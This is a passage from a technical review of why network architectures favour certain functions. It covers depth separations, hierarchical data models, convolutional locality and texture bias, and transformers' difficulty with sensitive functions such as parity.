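A shallow network can't avoid the problem by approximating the function. Take the 1,024 evenly spaced points 0, 1/1024, 2/1024, ..., 1023/1024, and label them alternately 0 and 1. The tent map composed ten times gives every label correctly. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 101 straight pieces, and each piece crosses the value 1/2 at most once, so the predicted label changes at most 101 times. This leaves at most 102 runs of points with the same prediction. The true labels alternate within each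 run, so about half the predictions are wrong. The network makes at least 461 errors on the 1,024 points, an error rate of about 45%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Telgarsky's 2016 theorem extends the gap to shallower networks that are still fairly deep. For example, a network of about 24,000 ReLU units in 16,000 layers can compute a function that no network with at most 20 layers and about a million units can approximate with an average error below 1/64. The theorem also applies when the shallower network has units that output the largest of their inputs, as many convolutional networks do.

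Even a deep network with a limited number of weights can produce only a small share of all possible labellings of a large set of points, so depth doesn't make most functions representable with few weights. Telgarsky proved that if the labels are random and there are enough points, even a deep network probably gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong. Enough here means roughly the number of weights times the square of the number of layers, apart from a logarithmic factor.

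The repeated tent map is also simple only in the number of units it needs. After ten compositions, each linear piece of its graph has a slope of 1,024 or −1,024. ReLU networks with random weights seldom produce such fast oscillations, and gradient training fits these oscillations last.

### One extra layer in many dimensions

The tent map's gap requires many layers and a very steep graph. In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2015) found a gap between two and three layers for much less steep functions. They count the output as a layer, so their networks have one and two hidden layers. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, a 2026 review, counts only hidden layers and describes the same result as a gap between one and two layers.

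They proved that for every large enough number of inputs d, there is a function g that a three-layer network with a width of order d^(19/4) can compute. For a particular distribution of inputs, any two-layer network approximating g has a mean squared error above a fixed constant unless its width grows exponentially with d. The result holds for ReLU, threshold and most other common units, regardless of the size of the weights.

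The function g depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin, so a three-layer network can handle it easily. The first hidden layer approximates the square of each input coordinate, the sum of these squares is the squared distance, and the second hidden layer applies a function to that sum.

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit's output changes along only one direction of the input space, so it is made up of waves that run along that direction. The distribution of inputs blurs each direction into a narrow tube. The function g contains high-frequency waves in all directions equally, but in d dimensions the tubes from N units cover only about N × e^(−d) of the directions. A good approximation therefore requires N to be exponentially large in d.

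The theorem describes how the widths grow but doesn't specify the constants. At d = 100, even d^(19/4) is about three billion, so an engineer can't use the theorem to choose the number of layers for a given problem. Separations between greater depths are also harder to prove. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) reports a known obstacle to proving them beyond depth 4 for functions that are efficiently computable and not too steep.

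Whether a function needs depth also depends on the units. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that circuits of AND and OR gates with a fixed number of layers need exponentially many gates to compute parity. Eldan and Shamir contrast this with neural networks, which can compute parity with one hidden layer, as in the construction described earlier.

### Trees of small functions

These examples are single, specially built functions. A broader class consists of functions made by combining a few inputs at a time, such as

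f(x1, …, x8) = h3(h21(h11(x1, x2), h12(x3, x4)), h22(h13(x5, x6), h14(x7, x8))).

Each of the seven small functions takes two numbers and returns a single number. A deep network can have a group of units for each function, with the groups arranged in the same tree.

Mhaskar and Poggio (2016), in *Deep vs. Shallow Networks*, compared how many units guarantee an error of at most ε. Let r be the smoothness of the functions, meaning the number of times we can differentiate them with bounded results. Ignoring constants, the numbers are

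shallow: ε^(−d/r)

deep: (d − 1) × ε^(−2/r).

For d = 8, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, the shallow network needs about 10^8 units and the deep one about 7 × 100 = 700. With 16 inputs, they need about 10^16 and 1,500. The gap is smaller for smoother functions. With eight inputs and r = 2, the shallow network needs about 10,000 units and the deep one about 70.

The exponents come from the number of variables that must be handled together. When r = 1, the function's slope is bounded, so its values at points about 0.1 apart determine the function to within about 0.1. A grid with that spacing has 10^8 points in eight dimensions and only 100 in two. The deep network approximates seven functions of two variables instead of one function of eight. Small errors in the lower functions stay small as they pass up the tree because the higher functions have bounded slopes.

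The original proof assumes smooth units, but Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep*, derive the same exponents for ReLU networks when r = 1. They also show that the network's connections don't have to match the tree exactly, as long as they contain it. The advantage of depth should disappear for functions that are not compositional, as *Learning Functions* (2016) predicts.

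The shallow figure is the best possible guarantee for all smooth functions of eight variables. Functions built as trees are only a small part of that class, so a shallow network might do better than this figure on some of them. Poggio and colleagues accept that proving a gap between shallow and deep networks requires specific functions that shallow networks cannot approximate, and they give an example of a repeatedly composed polynomial for which no such proof exists. Telgarsky, and separately Eldan and Shamir, proved gaps for other functions, but not for every tree.

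### Learning a hierarchy from examples

Training may fail to find a small network even when one exists. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) studies learning with artificial data from the Random Hierarchy Model. The model generates an input by replacing a class label with a short string of high-level features, then replacing each of those with a string of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. If each string has s features, the input has d = s^L features.

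Every label and feature has m alternative strings, called synonyms. A feature P might be written as ab or as ca, and swapping one for the other never changes the label. The rules are drawn at random once and stay fixed, and no string can stand for two features. The network receives only the lowest-level features and the label.

Suppose there are eight classes and eight features at each level, with m = 8, s = 2 and L = 3. There are then 8^8, or about 17 million, possible inputs of eight symbols. A learner that recognises synonyms can replace each pair with the feature it stands for, which shortens the input from eight symbols to four, then two, and finally to the label.

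Synonyms can be found by counting. At any position, two pairs with the same meaning occur with each class equally often, because the label depends only on the feature they stand for. Pairs with different meanings usually have slightly different class frequencies, since the rules are random. To see the difference, the learner needs enough examples for it to stand out from chance variation. With 4,096 examples in the case above, a given pair appears at a given position with a given class about eight times. Chance changes a count of eight by roughly 35%, which is also the typical size of the real differences. In general the two are equal when the number of examples is

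P* = n_c × m^L,

where n_c is the number of classes.

Cagnetta and colleagues found in experiments that deep convolutional networks learned the task with about this many examples. Deep fully connected networks gave similar results, so the convolutional wiring was not essential. Networks with a single hidden layer, which they tested on inputs of four symbols, had to be trained on a roughly constant fraction of all possible inputs.

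The difference grows quickly with input length. Adding a fourth level to the example doubles the input to 16 symbols and raises P* from 4,096 to 32,768. The number of possible inputs rises from 17 million to about 280 trillion.

The researchers tested whether the networks used synonyms by swapping the synonyms and measuring how much each layer's activity changed. At about P* training examples, the second layer stopped distinguishing the lowest-level synonyms, and the next layers stopped distinguishing higher-level ones. The researchers also proved that, in a simplified network trained with one step of gradient descent, this invariance appears when the correlations become detectable.

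Even deep networks again needed exponentially many examples when trained in the "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move and the network keeps its initial features. Networks also don't necessarily make the best use of the counts, since a clustering method that compares all the class frequencies at once can identify the lowest-level synonyms with about √n_c times fewer examples.

Later work extends the model. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) trained diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise, and found that they needed about m^(L+1) examples, though it tested this formula only for two levels. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) cites an analysis of irregular trees and a network that learned the hierarchy about as efficiently without passing error signals back through all its layers. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) analyses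 targets built in stages from continuous inputs, because two-layer networks can already learn many of the simpler targets theorists had used. The theory is still incomplete for shallow networks, and *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) calls the gap between m^L examples for deep networks and m^(s^L) for shallow ones a conjecture.

### When the lower levels give no clue

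Counting works only if individual pairs carry information about the label. Cagnetta and colleagues also built a version of their data in which every pair is equally common in every class. The label still comes from the same kind of hierarchy, and a deep network can still express it compactly. But even after training on more than 90% of possible inputs, deep convolutional networks often did little better than guessing. With two classes, two features and two synonyms, this version is the parity problem.

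*Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) proved a similar result for a fractal. The Cantor set is built by removing the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining part, and so on. The task is to tell points in the intervals that remain after n steps from points in the gaps. A deep network can do this with few units by folding the copies of the pattern on top of each other, as in the tent map, while a shallow network needs exponentially many.

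Whether gradient descent can learn the task depends on which gaps the examples to reject come from. If they all come from the smallest gaps, the gradient is usually no use to a network with random starting weights. After ten steps the remaining intervals cover less than 2% of the line, so the network's few bends will probably all miss them, and its output is a straight line on each interval. In each interval at the last step, the points to accept lie in the outer thirds and the points to reject lie in the middle third. Both groups have the same average position, so their effects on the gradient cancel. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that the gradient over the whole distribution is then zero with high probability, and the network's error stays at 50%.

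Networks learn much better when the training examples come from large gaps as well as small ones. In experiments with a two-dimensional Cantor set of five levels, networks of depth 5 learned the task almost perfectly, and deeper networks used their weights more efficiently than shallower ones. Accuracy fell sharply as the researchers moved examples into the finest gaps. Two other fractals showed the same pattern, but for a third, the Sierpinski triangle, the position of the examples did not affect the accuracy of wide networks.

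Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that, in general, gradient training fails to learn a function when shallow networks can hardly beat chance on it, even if a deep network could compute it exactly. The tent map composed with itself many times would be such a function. They proved this only for Cantor sets and particular starting weights.

The conjecture still allows some functions that need depth to be learned. A depth separation only requires that small shallow networks cannot approximate the function well, and they may still do much better than chance. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* proves that a three-layer network can learn the function that indicates whether a point lies inside a ball, which two-layer networks of reasonable size cannot approximate accurately. In practice, depth is probably most useful for functions like these, where a rough solution is available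 early in training and additional layers improve it.

### How hierarchical natural data are

Photographs and sentences look hierarchical, since objects have parts and phrases contain words. For images, Mhaskar and Poggio support this impression with known statistics. Nearby pixels tend to be similar, and the statistics stay much the same when an image is shifted or rescaled. Earlier research had linked these properties to images made of patches that partly hide one another, and Mhaskar and Poggio argue that the parts of objects behave like smaller objects. This is a reason to expect hierarchy in images, but it doesn't show whether the function from an image to its label breaks into small steps.

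Cagnetta and colleagues roughly compared their formula's prediction with CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. They assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature, for which the formula gives about 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, comparable to what modern networks need. The agreement is weak evidence because the researchers chose the number of levels and synonyms by judgement and the resulting range is wide.

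An older result suggests that some natural tasks don't require much depth to express. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) trained networks with one hidden layer to copy the outputs of deep ones. On speech sounds and CIFAR-10, the copies reached accuracies that only deep networks had achieved. So depth may have helped mainly by making good functions easier to find from the original labels. The experiment is weak evidence about harder tasks, but it fits the view that shallow networks can make a useful start on natural data.

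Real data also violate several assumptions of the Random Hierarchy Model. Words can have more than one meaning, some synonyms are far more common than others, and the parts of an object don't stay in fixed positions. For language, Cagnetta and colleagues propose a more direct test: exchange expressions with the same meaning and measure whether a model's internal activity becomes insensitive to the change as its training set grows.

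## What convolution makes cheap: local and repeated patterns

Depth lets a network build functions from smaller ones, but it does not determine which inputs the smaller functions combine. In a fully connected layer, each unit receives every input. In a convolutional layer, designed for images, each unit receives only a small patch of the image. This restriction is called locality. Convolutional layers also use weight sharing, in which units at different positions have the same weights, so the layer applies the same test to every patch. Each set of shared weights is called a filter, and its outputs at all positions form a channel.

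Take a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels, which contains 3,072 numbers, and a layer that turns it into ten channels of the same size. The layer has 10,240 units. If the patches are 3 × 3 pixels and we ignore thresholds, the layer needs these weights:

| Layer | Inputs per unit | Separate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3,072 | 31,457,280 |
| Local, without weight sharing | 27 | 276,480 |
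| Convolutional | 27 | 270 |

Locality divides the number of weights by about 114, and weight sharing divides it by another 1,024. For a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, the fully connected layer would have about 76 billion weights, while the convolutional layer would still have 270.

These restrictions make it easy to look for the same local pattern everywhere. One filter can detect a vertical edge at any position, and pooling, which merges the outputs from neighbouring positions, can then reduce the results to a single answer for the whole image. Comparing distant pixels becomes harder. With 3 × 3 patches, each layer extends the region a unit depends on by one pixel on each side, so without pooling, a unit needs 16 layers to depend on both the left and right edges of a 32-pixel image. Functions that treat positions differently also become harder to express, because every filter applies everywhere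 and pooling over the whole image discards the location.

A fully connected network with independent, identically distributed initial weights has no preference for local patterns, because its inputs are interchangeable. Rearranging an image's pixels scatters a local pattern across the image, so no single filter in a convolutional network covers it.

### A gap in the number of examples

A wide enough fully connected network can compute anything that a convolutional network can, by setting the unneeded weights to zero and keeping weights equal wherever the convolution shares them. A proof that convolution helps must therefore take training into account. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) gave such a proof for a simple task in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* The input is a list of 2d numbers drawn independently from a Gaussian, and the label depends on whether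 the sum of the squares of the first d numbers is larger than that of the last d.

Suppose we rotate all the training and test inputs in the same way. If we also rotate the weights of each first-layer unit, its weighted sum of the inputs stays the same. Gaussian starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and each step of SGD changes a unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs, so the weights stay rotated in the same way throughout training. A fully connected network therefore does equally well on the rotated and original data.

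Gaussian inputs also have the same distribution after any rotation, so rotating them amounts to keeping the inputs and rotating the function that labels them. If the network can learn the original function from n examples, it can learn every rotated version from n examples too. These versions vary along d² independent angles, so the number of clearly different ones grows exponentially with d². Each label provides at most one bit, so picking out the right version takes on the order of d² examples.

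The convolutional network in the proof adds up the squares within each half of the input and only has to learn how to weigh the two sums. The number of examples it needs does not depend on d. For an input the size of a small colour photograph, d is 1,536 and d² is about 2.4 million. The theorem does not specify the constant factor that multiplies d².

This network's wiring fits the task perfectly, so the theorem shows how large the benefit can be but doesn't establish its size for object recognition. Li and colleagues also compared standard networks on the task of deciding whether the first colour channel of a CIFAR-10 photograph had a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks with ten channels per layer consistently did better than fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer.

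The rotation argument does not cover the optimiser Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately. But Adam still treats all inputs alike, so rearranging them makes no difference. For this case, Li and colleagues used a row of d pixels in which two are white and the rest black. The label depends on whether the white pixels are adjacent or have one black pixel between them. When there are few training images, some rearrangement of the pixels often leaves them all unchanged but turns a new image from one class into the other. The network cannot distinguish the two versions of the new image, so it must get one wrong. It needs at least d/10 examples to reduce its average error to a quarter. A convolutional network that fits nine examples has a 99% probability of making no errors, however long the row is.

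### Locality and weight sharing separately

Li and colleagues' proof does not separate the two restrictions. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, compared learners with both restrictions to learners with locality alone. The target was a sum of random functions, each depending on a patch of t neighbouring inputs, and the learner used patches of s inputs. If s is at least t, the error after P examples falls roughly as

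P^(−α/s),

where a larger α means a smoother target. The total number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. With α = 1 and s = 3, reducing the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many examples. A learner whose patches cover all of nine inputs would need a billion times as many.

Weight sharing does not change the exponent, but a learner without it needs more examples by a factor equal to the number of patches, because it has to learn the same small function again at every position. Favero and colleagues conclude that locality is the main source of the advantage. The factor can still be large, since a 224 × 224 photograph has about 50,000 pixel positions. In the task with two white pixels, learning the pattern separately at each position would remove most of the benefit of convolution.

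If the model's patches are smaller than the target's, the error stops falling at some level above zero. If they are larger than necessary, the error falls more slowly, because the exponent depends on the model's patch size, s, and not on the target's, t. The error also fell faster with smaller patches on CIFAR-10.

These results describe kernel regression, which corresponds to a very wide network with one hidden layer whose weights barely move during training. The derivation also relies on approximate methods from physics, although simulations matched it closely. Networks that learn new features might discover that only a few inputs matter, but this can be slow, as with sparse parity. Locality helps these networks too. Favero and colleagues cite a proof that local networks, with or without weight sharing, can learn some functions of a short run of consecutive bits in a reasonable time, while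 fully connected networks cannot.

### Fitting a single image

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017) showed in *Deep Image Prior* that a convolutional network favours natural-looking images even without training on a collection of them. They gave a network with two million randomly initialised weights a fixed block of noise as input and adjusted the weights until the output matched one target image. The network fitted a photograph quickly, even with some noise added, but took much longer to fit pure noise or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled.

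This difference in speed makes it possible to repair damaged images. When the target is a noisy photograph, the network reproduces the underlying image before it reproduces the noise, so stopping training early gives a cleaner picture. In one example, the network had recovered most of a heavily compressed image after 2,400 steps, without the blocky marks that compression leaves. By 50,000 steps it had reproduced the marks too.

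Ulyanov and colleagues scored the results in decibels, where 10 more decibels mean a tenth of the squared error. On nine noisy colour images, their best version scored 31.00, between two standard methods that also need no training set (30.26 and 31.42). On one test set of small images enlarged fourfold, the network scored 29.90, compared with 28.43 for ordinary interpolation and 32.10 for a network trained on many images.

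The network could eventually fit almost any image, so the experiment measures how hard images are to find by training, not whether the network can express them. Part of the preference may be spectral bias, since shuffling a photograph's pixels adds a lot of high-frequency detail. The preference also depends on more than convolution, because deeper networks filled in missing regions better, while adding connections that skip layers made the results much worse.

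### Preferred directions

Convolutional networks also differ from one another in what they learn easily. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested them on a very simple task. They built each 32 × 32 image by adding or subtracting a fixed pattern, then adding strong noise that did not overlap with it. The label showed whether the pattern was added or subtracted, so a single unit with suitable weights could classify every image correctly.

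When the patterns were waves of different frequencies and orientations, several well-known networks learned some waves from 10,000 examples and failed on others. Even DenseNet, a large and accurate image classifier, generalised for only a few of the waves, and simple logistic regression did better. Most of the networks fitted nearly all the training images, so they had memorised the noise instead of finding the pattern. Removing the pooling layers made results much more even across frequencies. Pooling reduces the number of positions, so different waves can become indistinguishable, and noise from one wave then hides the signal in another.

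Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then found each architecture's preferred directions without training the networks. They drew random weights many times, measured how strongly the output responded to small input changes in each direction, and ranked the directions by average response. The rankings differed between architectures. DenseNet's ranking was not ordered from low to high frequency, and the first directions of ResNet-18, a convolutional network with residual connections, each combined many separate frequencies. Spectral bias alone therefore does not describe these preferences.

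The rankings also predicted behaviour on photographs. The researchers added a faint pattern to each CIFAR-10 training image that revealed its class. If the pattern lay along one of ResNet-18's most preferred directions, the network relied on it and did very badly on normal test images. If it lay along one of the least preferred, the network made little use of it and classified test images almost as well as usual.

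In another test, they transformed all the images to swap the most and least preferred directions. The transformation loses no information, and the networks still fitted the training images, but their test accuracy dropped sharply. The transformation only rotates or reflects the input space, so by Li and colleagues' argument it would not affect a fully connected network trained by SGD from Gaussian weights. According to *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025), Movahedi and colleagues later proposed that the preferred directions persist through training, but this is still a hypothesis.

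### Texture, shape and the training data

A photograph of a cat contains both the texture of fur and the shape of a cat, and either could tell a network what it shows. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which the two disagreed, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed them to people and to four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, these shares matched the shape:

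| Observer | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The networks' preference for texture depends on the training data, so locality alone doesn't explain it, even though texture is a repeated local pattern. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless for predicting the category. When they trained the same ResNet-50 architecture on the repainted images, the share of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%.

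The texture preference is therefore not a fixed property of convolution. ImageNet allows it because small patches contain most of the information needed to choose a category. A version of ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right category among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full network. On the repainted images, the limited version scored 10.0% and the full network 79.0%.

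The architecture may still contribute. The repainted images forced the network to use shape, so they show that it can learn to do so, but not which cue it would rely on if both worked equally well. Changing only the data moved the score by almost 60 points, so scores from 2018 are weak evidence about current vision models, which were trained on other data.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, measured a related property in newer networks, using versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They divided each network's sensitivity to low frequencies by its sensitivity to high ones. After further training on a classification task, the ratio was 3.18 for a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and relates them through attention, and 1.59 and 0.57 for two convolutional networks of different depths.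 Replacing ReLU with a smoother function raised the 1.59 to as much as 2.42, so the choice between convolution and attention is only one influence on the ratio. The ratio does not measure shape preference, because a smooth patch of colour has low frequencies too.

### The same cues in three architectures

A fairer test of architecture keeps the data fixed and makes all the cues equally useful. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used images of simple objects whose colour, size, shape and orientation always varied together, so each cue alone predicted the label. They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional ResNet and a vision transformer, then tested them on images where the cues disagreed.

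All three networks relied mainly on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer used almost nothing else, while the ResNet also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour no longer predicted the label, the networks relied mainly on size. On photographs of faces, all three relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The results hardly varied over ten sets of starting weights.

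Scimeca and colleagues attribute the shared order to the Kolmogorov complexity of the cues. As a proxy, they looked for the smallest ResNet that could memorise the labels for each cue. This took about 1,200 weights for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape, and even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. Because this measures complexity under one architecture, it cannot show that the cues are as simple or complex for the other two architectures, or for a universal machine.

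They also studied how much of the weight space corresponded to reliance on each cue. Starting from a ResNet that relied on one cue, they shifted its weights by random amounts and retrained it on images where every cue predicted the label. Networks that had relied on colour returned to colour even after large shifts, while the others gradually switched to it. By this measure, solutions based on colour occupied the largest region of weight space and those based on orientation the smallest.

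The agreement between such different architectures is evidence for a shared bias, but these cues make agreement easy. The average brightness of the red, green and blue channels is enough to identify the colour of an object on a black background, and networks tend to learn such averages first. Identifying orientation requires comparing the positions of many pixels, and its measured complexity is more than 200 times that of colour. The wave patterns of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, which a single unit can detect equally well, did not differ in complexity in this way, and on them even convolutional networks differed from one another in their biases.

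## What attention makes cheap: functions with low sensitivity

A convolutional layer combines the same neighbouring positions for every input. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, can pass information from any position to any other, in amounts that depend on the input.

Suppose the input is a string of n bits. Each position starts with a vector, which is a list of numbers that encodes the bit and its place in the string. The layer then works as follows:

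1. It multiplies each position's vector by three weight matrices, which gives the position a query, a key and a value.
2. To update position i, it multiplies i's query by the key of each position j, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score s_ij.
3. It turns the scores into positive attention weights that add up to 1, using w_ij = e^(s_ij) / Σ_m e^(s_im). This is the softmax.
4. It averages the values of all positions with these weights and adds the result to i's vector.

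A small fully connected network then processes each position separately, and layer normalisation rescales the result. After the last layer, the vector at one position gives the answer.

The average in step 4 limits how much a single bit can matter. If all the scores are equal and the values are the bits themselves, the average is the fraction of 1s. Flipping one bit changes it by 0.01 when there are 100 bits, and by 0.0001 when there are 10,000. Unequal scores can give one bit more weight, but if every score lies between −B and B, no attention weight can exceed e^(2B)/n. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, cite earlier proofs of a similar limit for a whole transformer without layer normalisation, where flipping one bit changes the output at any other position by at most an amount of order 1/n.

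Attention can still concentrate on one position. A position gets half the total weight when its score exceeds the others by ln(n − 1), which is about 4.6 for 100 bits and 9.2 for 10,000, and the remaining positions share the other half. So a layer can easily read a few chosen bits or average over all of them, but it can't easily let every bit have a large effect.

Majority and parity both depend only on the number of 1s, so the fully connected part could in principle compute either from the average of the bits. For majority, the output has to switch only once, at an average of 0.5, but for parity of 100 bits it has to switch every time the average changes by 0.01. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) argues that such frequent switching requires larger weights and makes the loss curve more sharply around the solution.

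### Counting the bits that matter

The sensitivity of a Boolean function on n bits is the number of input bits that change the output when flipped, averaged over all 2^n inputs.

Flipping any bit changes parity, so its sensitivity is n, the highest possible. A function that copies one bit has a sensitivity of 1, however long the input. For the majority of three bits, no single flip changes the output on 000 or 111. On each of the other six inputs, such as 110, two of the three possible flips do, so the sensitivity averaged over all eight inputs is (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5. The majority of n bits has a sensitivity of about 0.8√n, or 8 for 101 bits. A Boolean function picked uniformly at random has a sensitivity of about n/2, because each flip changes the output about half the time.

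Sensitivity also has a meaning in terms of frequencies. If we write bits and outputs as −1 and +1, every Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities on different sets of bits. Hahn and Rofin use the standard result that sensitivity equals the sum, over these parities, of the squared weight times the number of bits in the set. The majority of three bits, for example, is

(x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2.

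Each term has a squared weight of 1/4, so the sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5, as before. Parities on many bits act like high-frequency waves, and Hahn and Rofin compare a preference for low sensitivity to the spectral bias of other networks.

### Random and trained transformers

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs, mostly on strings of 20 bits. When they drew the weights uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers computed functions with very low sensitivity. The LSTMs' functions were more sensitive, though still less so than random functions. With the smaller starting weights normally used, both architectures had low sensitivity and the gap between them was smaller.

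Random LSTMs also computed parity more often than random transformers did. Among 10 million random LSTMs on five-bit strings, about one in 30,000 computed it, compared with one in 4.3 billion if all functions were equally likely. None of 10 million random transformers did. On longer strings, the transformers' sensitivity fell relative to n, as expected from the dilution of single bits, while the LSTMs' sensitivity stayed high even at 200 bits.

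Bhattamishra and colleagues then trained both architectures on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. Both learned functions of low sensitivity first and more sensitive ones later. Once both fit every label, the transformers' functions were much less sensitive than the LSTMs'. On two collections of film reviews, sensitivity again rose during training, but the transformers did not end up less sensitive than the LSTMs. The difference in final sensitivity may therefore be specific to Boolean tasks.

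The largest contrast between transformers and LSTMs came from functions that depend on only a few bits. Given 30,000 training examples labelled with the parity of 4 of their 40 bits, transformers learned the function, while LSTMs fitted all the training examples but did little better than chance on new ones. LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, but transformers did not.

Transformers also learned the 4-bit parity when the researchers flipped 5% to 20% of the training labels. Their training accuracy settled at the share of correct labels, which shows that they had learned the rule without fitting the flipped labels. Some did fit them after much longer training, while LSTMs memorised them. The two architectures differed in the same way on the majority of 5 bits and on copying a single bit in long strings.

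Bhattamishra and colleagues do not claim that low sensitivity directly explains these successes. Transformers failed to generalise on the parity of 5 bits among 100, which has a sensitivity of only 5, and the two architectures did about equally well when the tasks used strings of varying length.

### Sharp and isolated solutions

A transformer can compute parity despite the limit on a single bit's influence, because layer normalisation can undo the dilution. It divides the numbers in a position's vector by their spread, which enlarges differences of about 1/n to about 1. Chiang and Cholak used this in 2022 to build a parity transformer by hand, but they could not find such a solution by training.

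Hahn and Rofin proved that sensitive functions need this enlargement. For fixed weights, the average squared enlargement must grow at least in proportion to s(f)/√n, apart from a logarithmic factor, where s(f) is the sensitivity of f. For parity this ratio is √n, so longer strings need either more enlargement or larger weights. For majority and single-bit functions, the bound does not grow.

A simplified example shows why this makes the solution fragile. With 10,000 bits, one flip changes an average by 0.0001. That change is divided by the spread, so the spread must also be about 0.0001 for the result to change by 1. If a slight adjustment to the weights adds an unrelated variation of 0.01, the change is divided by about 0.01 instead, and the flip changes the result by only 0.01. With 10 bits, a flip changes the average by 0.1, so the same adjustment would hardly matter.

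Their main theorem makes this precise. Take a transformer that outputs exactly −1 or +1, and move its weights a small distance in a random direction. For long enough strings, the expected squared change in the output is at least

s(f)/n,

minus a term that becomes negligible as the vectors get longer. This holds however small the distance, as long as the strings are long enough. The theorem requires vectors more than 12 times as long as the number of layers, which is true of typical language models.

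For parity, s(f)/n is 1, which is also the squared error of a network that outputs 0 on every string. The slightest change to a parity network's weights therefore makes it no more accurate than that network. For the majority of 10,001 bits, the bound is only about 0.008. The weight settings that compute a highly sensitive function are therefore sharp, isolated points, surrounded by settings that compute less sensitive functions. This fits the failure to find parity among random transformers. It also explains why a network that learns parity on short strings tends to fail on longer ones, since even a tiny error in the weights eventually makes the answer wrong as the strings get longer.

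Hahn and Rofin tested the theory by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. Sharpness, measured as the average change in output after random changes to the weights, rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for majority, copying the first bit and averaging the bits. In runs that learned the parity of 25 bits, sharpness jumped as the loss fell.

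The theorem describes the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes, and it covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Trained transformers do fail in the way it suggests. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that transformers could not fit even their training examples of parity, so the obstacle is optimisation and not just generalisation to new strings. Gradient descent is slow to find sparse parities in other networks too, but transformers have the additional problem that their solutions are sharp on long strings.

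In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved that random transformers almost surely compute functions with many zero-sensitivity strings once the input is long enough. A string has zero sensitivity if no single flip changes the output. Parity has no such strings, so it occupies zero volume in weight space. It is less clear how long the input must be, because copying the first bit also has no such strings (flipping that bit always changes the output), yet transformers learn to copy it at practical lengths.

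This may be because the theorem applies only to long inputs. For a transformer with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, it requires about n^59 strings of zero sensitivity, which is more than the total number of n-bit strings until n reaches about 540. At ordinary lengths, average sensitivity is the better guide to what transformers learn. Majority does not conflict with the theorem, since flipping one bit changes its output only on nearly balanced strings. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that majority occupies a positive volume.

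### Parity with a scratchpad

Transformers can learn parity if they write intermediate results on a scratchpad. For the string 1101, the running parities are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Each depends only on the current bit and the previous parity, so a single step has a sensitivity of at most 2, whatever the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin proved that the sensitivity per step also stays bounded for any machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time.

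In experiments, a transformer that wrote out running parities in a scratchpad had low sharpness even on strings of about 300 bits. With a scratchpad, the number of steps grows with the length of the string, whereas a single pass has to combine every bit in a fixed number of layers.

### When errors in the input favour a simpler function

A preference for low sensitivity helps when training labels contain errors, but it can hurt when the inputs contain errors. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) calculated labels from clean strings, then flipped each input bit with probability p before training. They tested the network on clean strings to see whether it had learned the true function.

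If each bit is flipped with probability p = 25%, a learner that does as well as possible on the noisy data will not learn the AND of three bits. When the noisy input is 111, the probability that the clean string was 111 is 0.75³, or 42%, so 0 is the better guess even there. Always answering 0 is wrong 12.5% of the time on the noisy data, while AND is wrong 14.5% of the time.

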